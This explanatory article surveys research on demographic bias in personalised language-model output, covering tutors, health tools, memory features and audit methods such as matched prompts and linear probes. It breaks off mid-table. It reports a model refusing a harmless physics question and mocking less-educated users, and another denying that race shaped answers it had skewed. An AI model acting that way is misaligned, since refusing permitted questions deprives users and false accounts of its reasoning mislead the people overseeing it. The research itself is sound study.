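# Demographic bias in generated text and its effects on personalised games, tutors and health tools

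## Personalised systems and demographic skew

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. Companies build these models into products that write something different for each user. In games, models write lines for non-player characters (characters the software controls) or act as a game master who steers the story. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) surveys both roles, among others. In tutoring apps, models explain schoolwork and comment on essays, and in health tools they answer questions about symptoms and medicines. A personalised system is a product that changes what it generates or offers according to information it has or infers about the user.

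Part of that information concerns the groups a user belongs to: gender, race, income, first language and disability. A demographic skew is a systematic difference in generated text that correlates with membership in such a group. The term is neutral, since a careful doctor would want some skews. Bias is a skew that the task does not justify. Many papers do not make this distinction and count any difference between groups as bias.

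### One question, from profile to answer

A tutoring app needs a profile of the student to personalise its answer when a twelve-year-old types "why is 2/3 bigger than 3/5?" It can get the details from the student directly. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2025) describes Learn Your Way, an experimental system that rewrites textbook chapters and has students enter their grade level and pick an interest such as sports, music or food. The app can also draw on records. Khanmigo, the tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, receives the problem on the student's screen, and between October 2025 and April 2026 Khan Academy tested the effect of adding a summary of recent right and wrong answers. Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* describes an opt-in feature that picks out favourite topics from earlier chats and lets the student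 edit or delete them.

None of these items names a group, but a school's database often has fields that do. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) point out in *Marked Pedagogies* that a feedback tool connected to such a database may receive those fields without any teacher typing them in. A demographic cue is anything in the model's input that states or suggests a group, which can include a first name.

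The app then adds the profile to the prompt. The pupil's question comes last in the text that reaches the model, after the system prompts. These are standing instructions that take precedence over the user's message and that the user normally cannot see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe them as layers: the company that trained the model writes one, the company that built the app appends another, and neither has to know what the other wrote.

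Prompts differ a good deal in how they introduce the profile. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, includes the message that ChatGPT used at the time. In it, OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that answers should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly related to it. By contrast, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), Khan Academy staff in one test gave the model an estimate of the student's mastery, explained the scale, and added one instruction: "Please tailor your tutoring style." They did not specify how, so the tailoring depended on the model's training.

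Next the model generates the answer by producing likely continuations of the entire prompt, so every line of the profile can influence the wording, even if it is unrelated to fractions. A line about basketball may turn 2/3 into two free throws out of three, and a line about race can shift the text by the same mechanism. Finally, the app shows the answer or acts on it. Khan Academy, for instance, tested a version of Khanmigo that offers a short review of weak prerequisite skills before a harder problem. In such an app, a skew can change what the pupil practises as well as how the explanation reads.

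### Three forms of skew

Suppose the tutor illustrates 2/3 with a word problem about a hospital, and over thousands of such problems the surgeon is nearly always a man and the nurse nearly always a woman. Every pupil reads the same text, so no pupil gets a worse lesson than a classmate, but the text portrays groups unequally. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, by the Edinburgh researcher Jacqueline Rowe, describes a test of the underlying associations. Rowe's team took more than 3,500 pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender (he or she vacuumed the entire house), used machine translation to cover 30 languages, and tested 24 models on them. The models associated women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Larger models showed the pattern more strongly than smaller ones. But for the stereotype that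 women are weak, the models tended towards neutral or reversed associations. This kind of test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, so it gives only indirect evidence about the word problems the model would write.

A personalised system can also give users different answers to the same question. For example, two pupils might ask a tutor to compare 2/3 and 3/5. One gets the full reasoning (in fifteenths, the fractions are 10/15 and 9/15), while the other, whose profile mentions a learning disability, gets praise and a rule to memorise. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers could depend on the user's name. They asked it to suggest 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and changed only the name the system had for the user. The mix of education and engineering projects changed with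 the name, but both names got the same mix when "some" replaced "5" in the request.

A pupil who types "y is 2/3 biger then 3/5" may also get a poorer answer than one who spells correctly, even if the profile is empty. Spelling, dialect and fluency in English vary with region, class and ethnicity, so a system that handles some ways of writing poorly will affect some groups more than others. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023), a study of systems that suggest ready-made replies to messages, gives a small example. Some casual spellings, such as "freeeezing" for "freezing", produced no suggestions. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered less accurately for users with weaker English or less education, although that study described these traits in a written profile instead of showing them in the user's own writing.

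Papers often sort such cases by the harm they cause. Representational harm is stereotyped or demeaning portrayal, allocative harm is an unequal share of resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harm is a product working less well for some people. Treating users differently can cause any of these harms.

### Where the skew comes from

In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next words in text from books, web pages and conversations. GENDER.ED notes that in this material doctors are more often men, nurses are usually women, and gender-diverse people appear far less. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce its patterns, including the unwelcome ones.

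Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves towards users, can remove a good part of this. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards preferred answers. Before that stage, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o-mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it answered 11 to both. Across 19 tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent in the final models, as rated by another language model. This is good evidence that post-training can work. However, the team picked those tasks partly because they showed bias, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to how much skew remains in current products.

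The designer's prompt can then reintroduce skew. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups their audience belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then wrote descriptions of various groups of people. All six showed more bias, measured as differences in the sentiment of the descriptions, when the label was in the system prompt, and the gap between the two placements widened with model size. A tutoring app that keeps a profile of a pupil may well put it in the system prompt, where the pupil can't read or correct it.

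### Fairness to the person asking

Much research on fair algorithms concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting sentence. The pupil with the fractions question, however, is using the system. Eloundou and colleagues call fair treatment of users first-person fairness, and fair treatment of the people a system ranks third-person fairness. For example, they suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

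Bias is harder to measure in text written for a user than in a decision about a person. An auditor can compare approval rates for loans, but comparing explanations of fractions means judging whether one user's text was less accurate, less complete or more stereotyped than another's, and people will disagree about some of those judgements. Comparing how users are treated also misses stereotypes that everyone receives. A word problem in which every surgeon is a man can treat all pupils equally and still portray women badly. Essay feedback is hard to classify when a teacher operates the tool and the pupil reads the result, because it involves both fairness to the user and fairness to the person being assessed.

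### Justified differences and disputed ones

Identical text for everyone would be a poor goal, because some facts about a user change the right answer to a question. Some medicines that are safe for most adults can harm a foetus, so a health tool that ignored a pregnancy would be dangerous. A user's race, by contrast, does not change the correct explanation of why 10/15 exceeds 9/15.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness researchers had come to overlook this. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 set equal treatment of groups as the ideal. They built eight question sets, some about facts (the US military draft applies to men but not women) and some about values (who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party). Each set has 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 that don't. A model's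 difference awareness is the share of the first thousand on which it picks the right group. Its contextual awareness is A/(A + F), where A is the number of those correct picks and F is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both alike.

Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure. Instructions to be unbiased mostly lowered difference awareness further. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. These models date from 2024, but the risk is general. A designer who uses a blanket instruction to suppress stereotypes may also suppress facts.

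*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, uses a stricter rule. It counts tailoring to age or gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly requests it, even for health questions whose answers depend on biological sex. That seems right when a system can only guess these traits from a voice, but it would be too strict for a patient who mentions a pregnancy and reasonably expects the tool to take it into account.

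Harder cases lie in between. If the profile of the pupil with the fractions question includes the label "English language learner", it is unclear whether the tutor should use shorter sentences, define "denominator" or correct the pupil's grammar along the way. Tan and colleagues tested how that label affects feedback on writing by giving four models, all since superseded, the same 600 eighth-grade essays with and without it. With the label, the comments focused more on spelling, verbs, tense and apostrophes, and used the words "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. The twenty words most typical of the labelled feedback made up about 8.7% of its content words, compared with 4.9% without the label. The team chose those words because they were more common with the label, so some increase was inevitable, and the words themselves are more informative than the size of the increase.

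The essays were identical, so the label caused the extra grammar corrections, which displaced comments on the argument. A teacher could still defend the corrections because language learners often need them, and Tan and colleagues write that adapting is not inherently undesirable and may be preferable to "blindness".

Ordinary users are similarly divided. Lucy and colleagues asked 491 crowd workers in the United States whether systems should behave the same way for all groups (invariance) or adjust to them (adaptation). Those who favoured adaptation cited social norms, cultural differences and matching the other person's style. Those against it feared false assumptions, and some found it "creepy" when a system got personal details right. For dialect, about as many people wanted reply suggestions to always adapt as wanted them to never adapt.

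The best argument for tailoring is that untailored answers are not neutral. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chatbots' recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods. When the request gave no sign of the user's identity, the recommendations suited white users best, measured by the racial make-up of the places. Other users had to disclose more to get an equally close match. The paper also supports the case against tailoring. American cities have a long history of steering minorities into certain districts, and a system that presumes a racial preference risks repeating it, often without disclosing that it has used race. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5% Black when the request gave no identity. For Black users the average was 17.1%, even in the cases where the model's answer, when asked, was that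 race had played no part.

Tailoring answers to a demographic group can also overlook how an individual differs from that group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that a demographic profile improved the match with users' values in five of seven models, by up to 0.27 on its accuracy score, but only by pulling answers towards a prototype of the group. Real conversation history partly offset this. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models left out useful options and amplified social stereotypes when the prompt included a user profile or retrieved memories.

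A system can instead tailor its responses to what the person has shown. When Khan Academy gave Khanmigo the student's mastery level, the tutor gave away the final answer 55% less often. Effects on learning were smaller. A review of weak prerequisite skills raised the rate of correct answers on the next problem by 2.7% (±2.5). A summary of recent attempts raised it by 3.4% (±3.8), so that gain could be zero. These modest gains did not require the tutor to know the student's demographic group.

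## How a system learns or guesses who the user is

A system can get demographic cues from profile fields, a user's name, the way they write, the subjects they bring up, and notes saved from earlier conversations. A profile field may name a group outright, but the model has to infer the group from the other cues. In those cases, users may not realise they have disclosed anything.

### Stated details

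In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested how a written profile of the user affects the accuracy of a model's answers. They placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 from a test of common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. In one, Alexei, from a Russian village with few schools, describes his fishing and his old car in broken English.

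The biographies affected Claude 3 Opus most. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography. In a comparison designed to isolate education, it scored 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little schooling and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling, so being Iranian lowered its accuracy far more when combined with little schooling. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this comparison. Llama 3 8B did worse on science with every biography than with none. It also scored lower for the educated American (67.4%) than for the uneducated one (74.3%), so a simple penalty for lack of education doesn't explain its results. With other biographies, all three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the user had little schooling or was not a native speaker.

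Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking. When a less educated Russian asked which bombs release more of their energy as heat, Claude said it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested fishing or folk music instead. When the same question came without a biography, Claude answered that nuclear bombs do.

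The study shows that a stated background can change whether a model's answer is right. The team concedes that its biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Alexei's biography also mixes a statement about schooling with a way of writing, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be quite different in a current product.

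### Names

A system can get a user's name from an account, a signature or a pasted letter, and the name suggests a gender and often an ethnicity without stating either. In OpenAI's test with "ECE" projects, changing the name changed the subject matter of the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have some evidence on whether a name also affects correctness, from male and female versions of some biographies that differed only in the name. Among highly educated users, Claude averaged 79.5% on the misconception questions for the men and 77.4% for the women, a significant difference. GPT-4's gap was about 0.3 points. Each version used a single name, so Claude's gap may be partly due to the particular names.

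### Dialect, spelling and fluency

An app can leave a profile field out of the prompt, but it cannot leave out the user's own wording. Researchers have borrowed a method from sociolinguistics to test what models associate with a dialect. They give a model the same statement in two dialects and compare how probable it then finds certain adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, define the difference for each adjective as

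q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English),

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for length. They used 260 statements and ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and framed the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. In all ten, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the scores of negative adjectives. Nigerian Standard English, which is from the same country but has more prestige, did better than American English for tenants and worse as the relationship became closer. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as race, although a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and may have caricatured them.

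These scores measure what a model associates with a speaker, and are little guide to the help that speaker would get. But they do show that a dialect can affect a model differently from a stated identity. In earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, which Abdullah and Orji extend, models described speakers more favourably when the text named their race than when only the dialect implied it.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar split between stated identity and dialect in text written for the user. Two open-weight models completed sentences taken from Wikipedia. The user either stated his race or nationality, or gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Compared with text for white users, the completions were slightly less negative when the user said he was Black or Singaporean, and slightly more negative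 when he used the dialect. The shifts were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the models also failed to complete the sentence more often when the user said he was Black, usually asking for the full prompt instead. The dialect produced no comparable rise. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers wrote it themselves, so real speakers might get different results.

Fluency affects the quality of the answer more directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. They had a model translate the requests into English at set levels of proficiency, from 1 to 4 for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models answered the same 5,000 translations, and a model judge (a language model that scores another's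 text) rated the answers out of five.

The models mirrored weak organisation and limited vocabulary in their answers, though not misspellings. This is a problem for users who want help with organisation or vocabulary. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-level improvement in the request, depending on the aspect, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Writing one level worse in several respects at once could therefore lower the quality of the answer about as much as switching to a model a tenth of the size.

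Part of this loss is unsurprising, because requests at the lowest level of content are vague or off-topic, and a human helper would struggle with them too. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. Grammatical mistakes alone may therefore do little harm. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.55), so the small differences between aspects are less reliable than the overall pattern.

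### Topics, and what a linear probe can detect

Even when a user writes flawless standard English, a model can guess their demographic group from stereotypes about the hobbies and food they mention. Asking the model what it has guessed is unreliable, since models often decline to answer or explain themselves inaccurately. Researchers can instead use a linear probe to examine the model's internal activity.

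As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. It has a list of weights w for each group, and calculates the group's score as

score(group) = w · h + b.

To score each group, the probe multiplies the model's activity by that group's weights entry by entry, adds up the products and then adds a constant b. It predicts the group with the highest score. The researcher sets the weights and constants by training the probe on examples where the right answer is known. Because the probe's calculation is so simple, high accuracy suggests that the information was already in the model's activity in an easily readable form.

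Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status in three small open-weight models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Each training example was a user's introduction followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". Some introductions gave the relevant detail, such as the user's age, and others gave no personal details and were labelled "no information". From the middle layers onwards, the probes classified the introductions with 100% accuracy.

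The team then simulated 14,000 conversations. After an introduction, the user in each conversation asked six times for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned neutral items such as bread or watching movies, and others mentioned items stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup (Asian) or beer (male).

Stereotyped topics changed the identity the models inferred, even when the user had stated none. In Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and in 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the same prediction rose from zero to 24.6%. The effect was smaller in OLMo, where stereotypically female topics did not significantly change the gender probe's predictions. When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user who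 had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama's story featured Korean street food and K-pop. A tester who only asks a chatbot what it knows about the user would miss these inferences.

Stating an identity helped the probes identify the user's group, but they sometimes made mistakes. After six rounds on neutral topics, Llama's probes still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time, while OLMo's accuracy for age fell to 67%. The task was harder when the topics conflicted with the stated identity, such as when a man asked about stereotypically female hobbies. When users had said they were non-binary or white, or when the topics were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of these conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe mostly predicted the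 stated group, except for gender, where it was wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

The effect on the text was narrower, as only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group in more answers, and only for gender. The increase was between 7.8% and 26.3% of answers to indirect questions, meaning requests for advice or stories in which the user's group was relevant. A probe shows that a model contains information, but does not prove that the model uses it. Probes can also be wrong on text unlike their training examples. In neutral conversations, where users had not stated an identity, predictions for Gemma became increasingly random, and age predictions for both Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child". The contrast between stereotyped and neutral conversations is therefore better evidence than any single prediction. Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer models back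 towards the identity that users had stated.

### What memory keeps

A system with memory can save a user's remark about a hobby as a sentence and add it to the prompt weeks later, where it works much like a profile field. Without memory, any guess the system makes about the user from that remark ends with the conversation.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT saves in practice. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the study. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 participants. Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the rest unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". The examples they list are English, so the search may have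 missed requests in other languages, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the memory entries contained data in categories given special legal protection, most often health, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. Of all entries, 52% recorded something psychological, usually a wish or goal. These figures are approximate because they rely on GPT-4o's labels, which matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on the legal categories.

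Some entries contain several cues at once, such as one recording that a user depends on ChatGPT's advice because money is short and doctors are hard to reach. Most entries were faithful to the conversation, and 84% overlapped directly with the user's own words. Some of the rest went beyond what the user had said. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar one could be more harmful if someone asks about an illness on a relative's behalf.

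### What a remembered profile changes

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether such notes alter judgements that should not depend on the user. They used a psychological test of emotional understanding with 42 short scenarios about other people. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is joy. Crowd workers judged whether people from contrasting backgrounds would answer each scenario differently, and the team dropped nine scenarios where at least a fifth of the judgements were yes.

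The team wrote 30 user profiles, each in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version, and put them in the system prompt as memory. One advantaged user is a white man with an endowed chair in history at an Ivy League university. His counterpart is a Black woman who teaches part-time at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for library loans. The team tested fifteen models with each version and with no profile. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of them, ordered by how far each model favoured the advantaged user.

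| Model | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user | Gap in points | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.96 | 70.81 | 5.15 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.62 | 76.57 | 5.05 | 84.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.10 | 77.37 | 2.73 | 90.91 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.91 | 62.24 | 2.67 | 84.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.42 | 62.31 | 2.11 | 78.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.33 | 82.03 | 1.30 | 84.85 |
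| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.92 | 69.49 | 0.43 | 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.69 | 65.56 | −6.87 | 63.64 |

Both versions changed the score significantly in 11 of the 15 models. Ten of the 11 got worse and GPT-OSS 20B improved. Some of these changes are too small to matter, such as Phi-4-mini's loss of less than half a point. The first six models in the table were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B was almost seven points more accurate for disadvantaged users.

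For several models, adding any user profile lowered scores far more than changing the profile from an advantaged user to a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B's score fell 20 points with advantaged profiles and less than three points further with disadvantaged ones. Much of the initial drop may be due to distraction, because irrelevant text without a profile had a similar effect. When the team put an unrelated question before each scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 53%. Only the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles is a demographic skew, and its exact size is uncertain. An appendix gives different scores, apparently from all 42 scenarios, in which Llama 3.1 405B has no significant gap and Qwen3 4B favours disadvantaged users.

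Such rich profiles can't show which detail matters, so Fang and colleagues also tested 81 plain combinations of age, gender, religion and race. Mistral Large 2 was about 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users, and Qwen3 4B without its reasoning mode was about 2 points less accurate. Most other effects changed direction from model to model. When the team reworded a related test as requests for advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse advice on how to react than it gave men, while Qwen3 4B with reasoning did somewhat better for non-binary users.

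Single statements about income, education or disability made no significant difference in three models. This is only limited reassurance, because two of the three, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS 20B, had shown no significant gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users to begin with. The team also found early signs that preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, can narrow the gap.

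### When the model is told to tailor

In the tests so far, nobody asked the model to adapt to the user's group, but some applications require this. For *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy, each aimed at men or women in one of four age bands. The prompts for a basic set of 48 messages specified only the audience and the position to argue, while those for a larger set of 1,320 added a region of the United States and a theme such as the economy or patriotism.

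Word choice followed familiar lines. In the larger set, the nouns most typical of GPT-4o's messages to men included "market", "trailblazer" and "adventure", while those to women leaned towards "comfort", "tradition" and "home". In the basic set, words of warmth such as "kind" and "caring" were strongly over-represented in messages to people over 65, with odds ratios between 3.4 and 6.3. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the words were no more typical of that group than of the others.)

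Islam also measured how forcefully the messages argued. One component, (C − H)/(C + H), compares words of certainty (C), such as "will" and "must", with hedges (H), such as "might" and "could". All three models hedged more than they asserted, and hedged significantly more when writing to women. GPT-4o averaged −0.19 for women and −0.06 for men. A combined index that also counts commands and verbs of control was significantly higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but not in Mistral. Differences by age varied with the model. The index measures wording, and nobody tested whether readers found the messages more persuasive.

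The paper concludes that added context enlarged the differences between groups. This is plausible, since a theme such as patriotism gives a model more stereotypes to draw on, but the evidence is weak. The basic set was too small to test for style or persuasion, so the comparison rests on word choice alone, which the paper mostly measured in different ways for the two sets. The difference in certainty within the larger set is better supported, because men and women received messages on the same themes, for the same regions and in support of the same positions.

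## Testing with prompts that differ only in identity

Most of the experiments described so far use matched prompts, also called counterfactual pairs, which are identical except for the demographic cue. The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the test thousands of times with little effort. But the test is easy to get wrong, because a model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the user's group.

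### Building the test

The researcher starts with a task, usually one where the right answer does not depend on demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used requests for advice about health, pay and the law. Its salary questions state the job, company and city, and the applicant's education and experience, so race and gender should not affect the figure.

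The next step is to write versions of the prompt that differ only in the cue. To test essay feedback, Tan and colleagues added "The student is Black / African American" to one prompt and "The student is White" to another, and kept the essay and the other instructions the same. The label "English language learner" had no contrasting label, so they compared it with a prompt that had no label. That comparison is less controlled because it also includes any effect of mentioning the student at all.

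Even careful researchers can vary more than the identity cue in their prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases under names that suggested different races and genders. When they reworded the instructions for some of the job applications, the gap between Black and white applicants seemed to reverse, with a raw difference of −0.32. But the names suggesting Black and white applicants had ended up on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

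The researcher then runs each prompt several times, because models normally choose words with some randomness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues, who re-ran unchanged prompts and found that one clinical system chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution over controlled drugs (17.9%). If changing a patient's race altered 8% of such decisions, the effect would be no larger than the variation from re-running the same prompt.

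Some audits remove the randomness instead. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) made its models always pick the most probable next word, which is equivalent to setting the "temperature" to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the product itself runs that way. Suppose a model tells one user to see a doctor with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45. At temperature zero, it would always tell the first user to see a doctor and never tell the second, so a 10-percentage-point gap would become 100 points. A gap between 0.95 and 0.55 would disappear, because the model would always tell both users to see a doctor.

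Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall average (a measure of its uncertainty) is

variance = (V + S/K) / n,

where V is how much questions differ from one another and S is how much answers to the same question vary. More answers shrink only the S term. In Miller's example, where S is twice V, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. After that, only more questions help.

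Finally, the researcher scores each answer, for example with a word count, a grade-level formula or a model judge, and subtracts one score from the other within each pair. This removes effects that the two versions share, such as the difficulty of the question. If the two groups' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap.

### Separating the cue from the edit

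Changing "male" to "female" changes a fact about a patient, but it also changes the text, and models are sensitive to small changes in text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias.

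Yang and colleagues argue that every matched-prompt test needs a baseline of harmless edits, ideally ones that change about as many words as the identity cue does. They applied this baseline to an earlier study, which had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

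Comparing flip rates is not enough because it ignores direction. A paraphrase and a gender swap could each change 15% of answers, with the paraphrase shifting the advice in both directions and the gender swap nearly always making it less urgent. The rates would match even though the gender swap revealed a bias. Flip rates also miss shifts too small to change the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues address both problems by using the model's probabilities and estimating the direction of the change. With this method, they found a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so the paraphrase baseline does not account for every effect.

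### Finding words typical of one group's text

Scores can only detect differences that the researcher thought to measure. Comparing all the words in text written for two groups can reveal others. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed the standard method in *Fightin' Words* (2008), using speeches in the US Senate. They found that simpler calculations were misleading. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's favoured common words such as "to" and "the", while dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's favoured rare words. In speeches about abortion, the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby".

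Their solution is to calculate a log-odds ratio for each word and divide it by its uncertainty. For a word w and two collections of text, A and B:

δ = log[(a + α) / (N_A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) / (N_B + α₀ − b − α)]

variance ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

z = δ / √variance

a and b are the number of times w appears in collections A and B, and N_A and N_B are the collections' total word counts. α and α₀ define a prior, which works like imaginary text added to both collections. α₀ is the length of this text in words, and α is the number of times w appears in it, usually set in proportion to w's frequency in a larger body of writing. The prior pulls δ towards zero for words with little evidence. A positive δ means w is more typical of A, and z measures how far δ is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

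Suppose two sets of feedback, A and B, contain 20,000 words each, and the prior adds 5,000 to each. "Grammar" appears 90 times in A and 40 times in B, with an α of 10. Then δ is about log(100/50), or 0.69, the variance is 1/100 + 1/50 = 0.03, and z is 4.0. A rare word that appears three times in A and never in B, with an α of 0.1, has a much larger δ of 3.4, but its variance is about 10.3, so z is only 1.1. The method therefore sensibly ranks "grammar" higher.

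*Marked Personas* (2023) applied this method to descriptions of people written by language models and called the results "marked words". The paper compares text about a marked group with text about an unmarked default, such as white people or men. For a combined group such as Black women, a word must stand out against both defaults. Tan and colleagues adapted the approach to feedback and kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. They focused on words that met both criteria in more than one model.

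That last condition is useful because, if 2,000 words had no true difference between groups, about 100 would still cross the 1.96 line by luck. The formula also treats each word as a separate draw, but a comment that mentions grammar once is likely to mention it again. As a result, z overstates how certain the difference is. Because z also grows with the amount of text, a difference that is trivial in size, as measured by δ, can become highly significant.

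Tan and colleagues checked how stable their lists were. With 300 essays, about 90% of the top 20 words for each comparison were significant, and with 600 essays all of them were. The lists depended more on the essay topic than on the number of essays. Between two writing assignments, the top words overlapped by 63% to 72% for labels about learning needs or motivation, but by only 24% to 38% for race and gender. Many of the words that differed were near-synonyms, so a list is better evidence of a theme than of any particular word.

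### Measuring the size of a paired difference

When each answer has a score, the question is whether the differences within pairs lean one way, and how strongly. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, had five models tutor a simulated student, and told the tutor that the student was, for instance, female or male. One of their scores is the share of the tutor's turns that guide the student step by step. They measured the effect size, meaning how large a difference is as distinct from how unlikely it is to be chance, with the rank-biserial correlation:

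r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−).

To calculate it, one ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. W+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences and W− is the sum for the negative ones. Suppose that in five pairs the score for boys minus the score for girls gives these results:

| Difference | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

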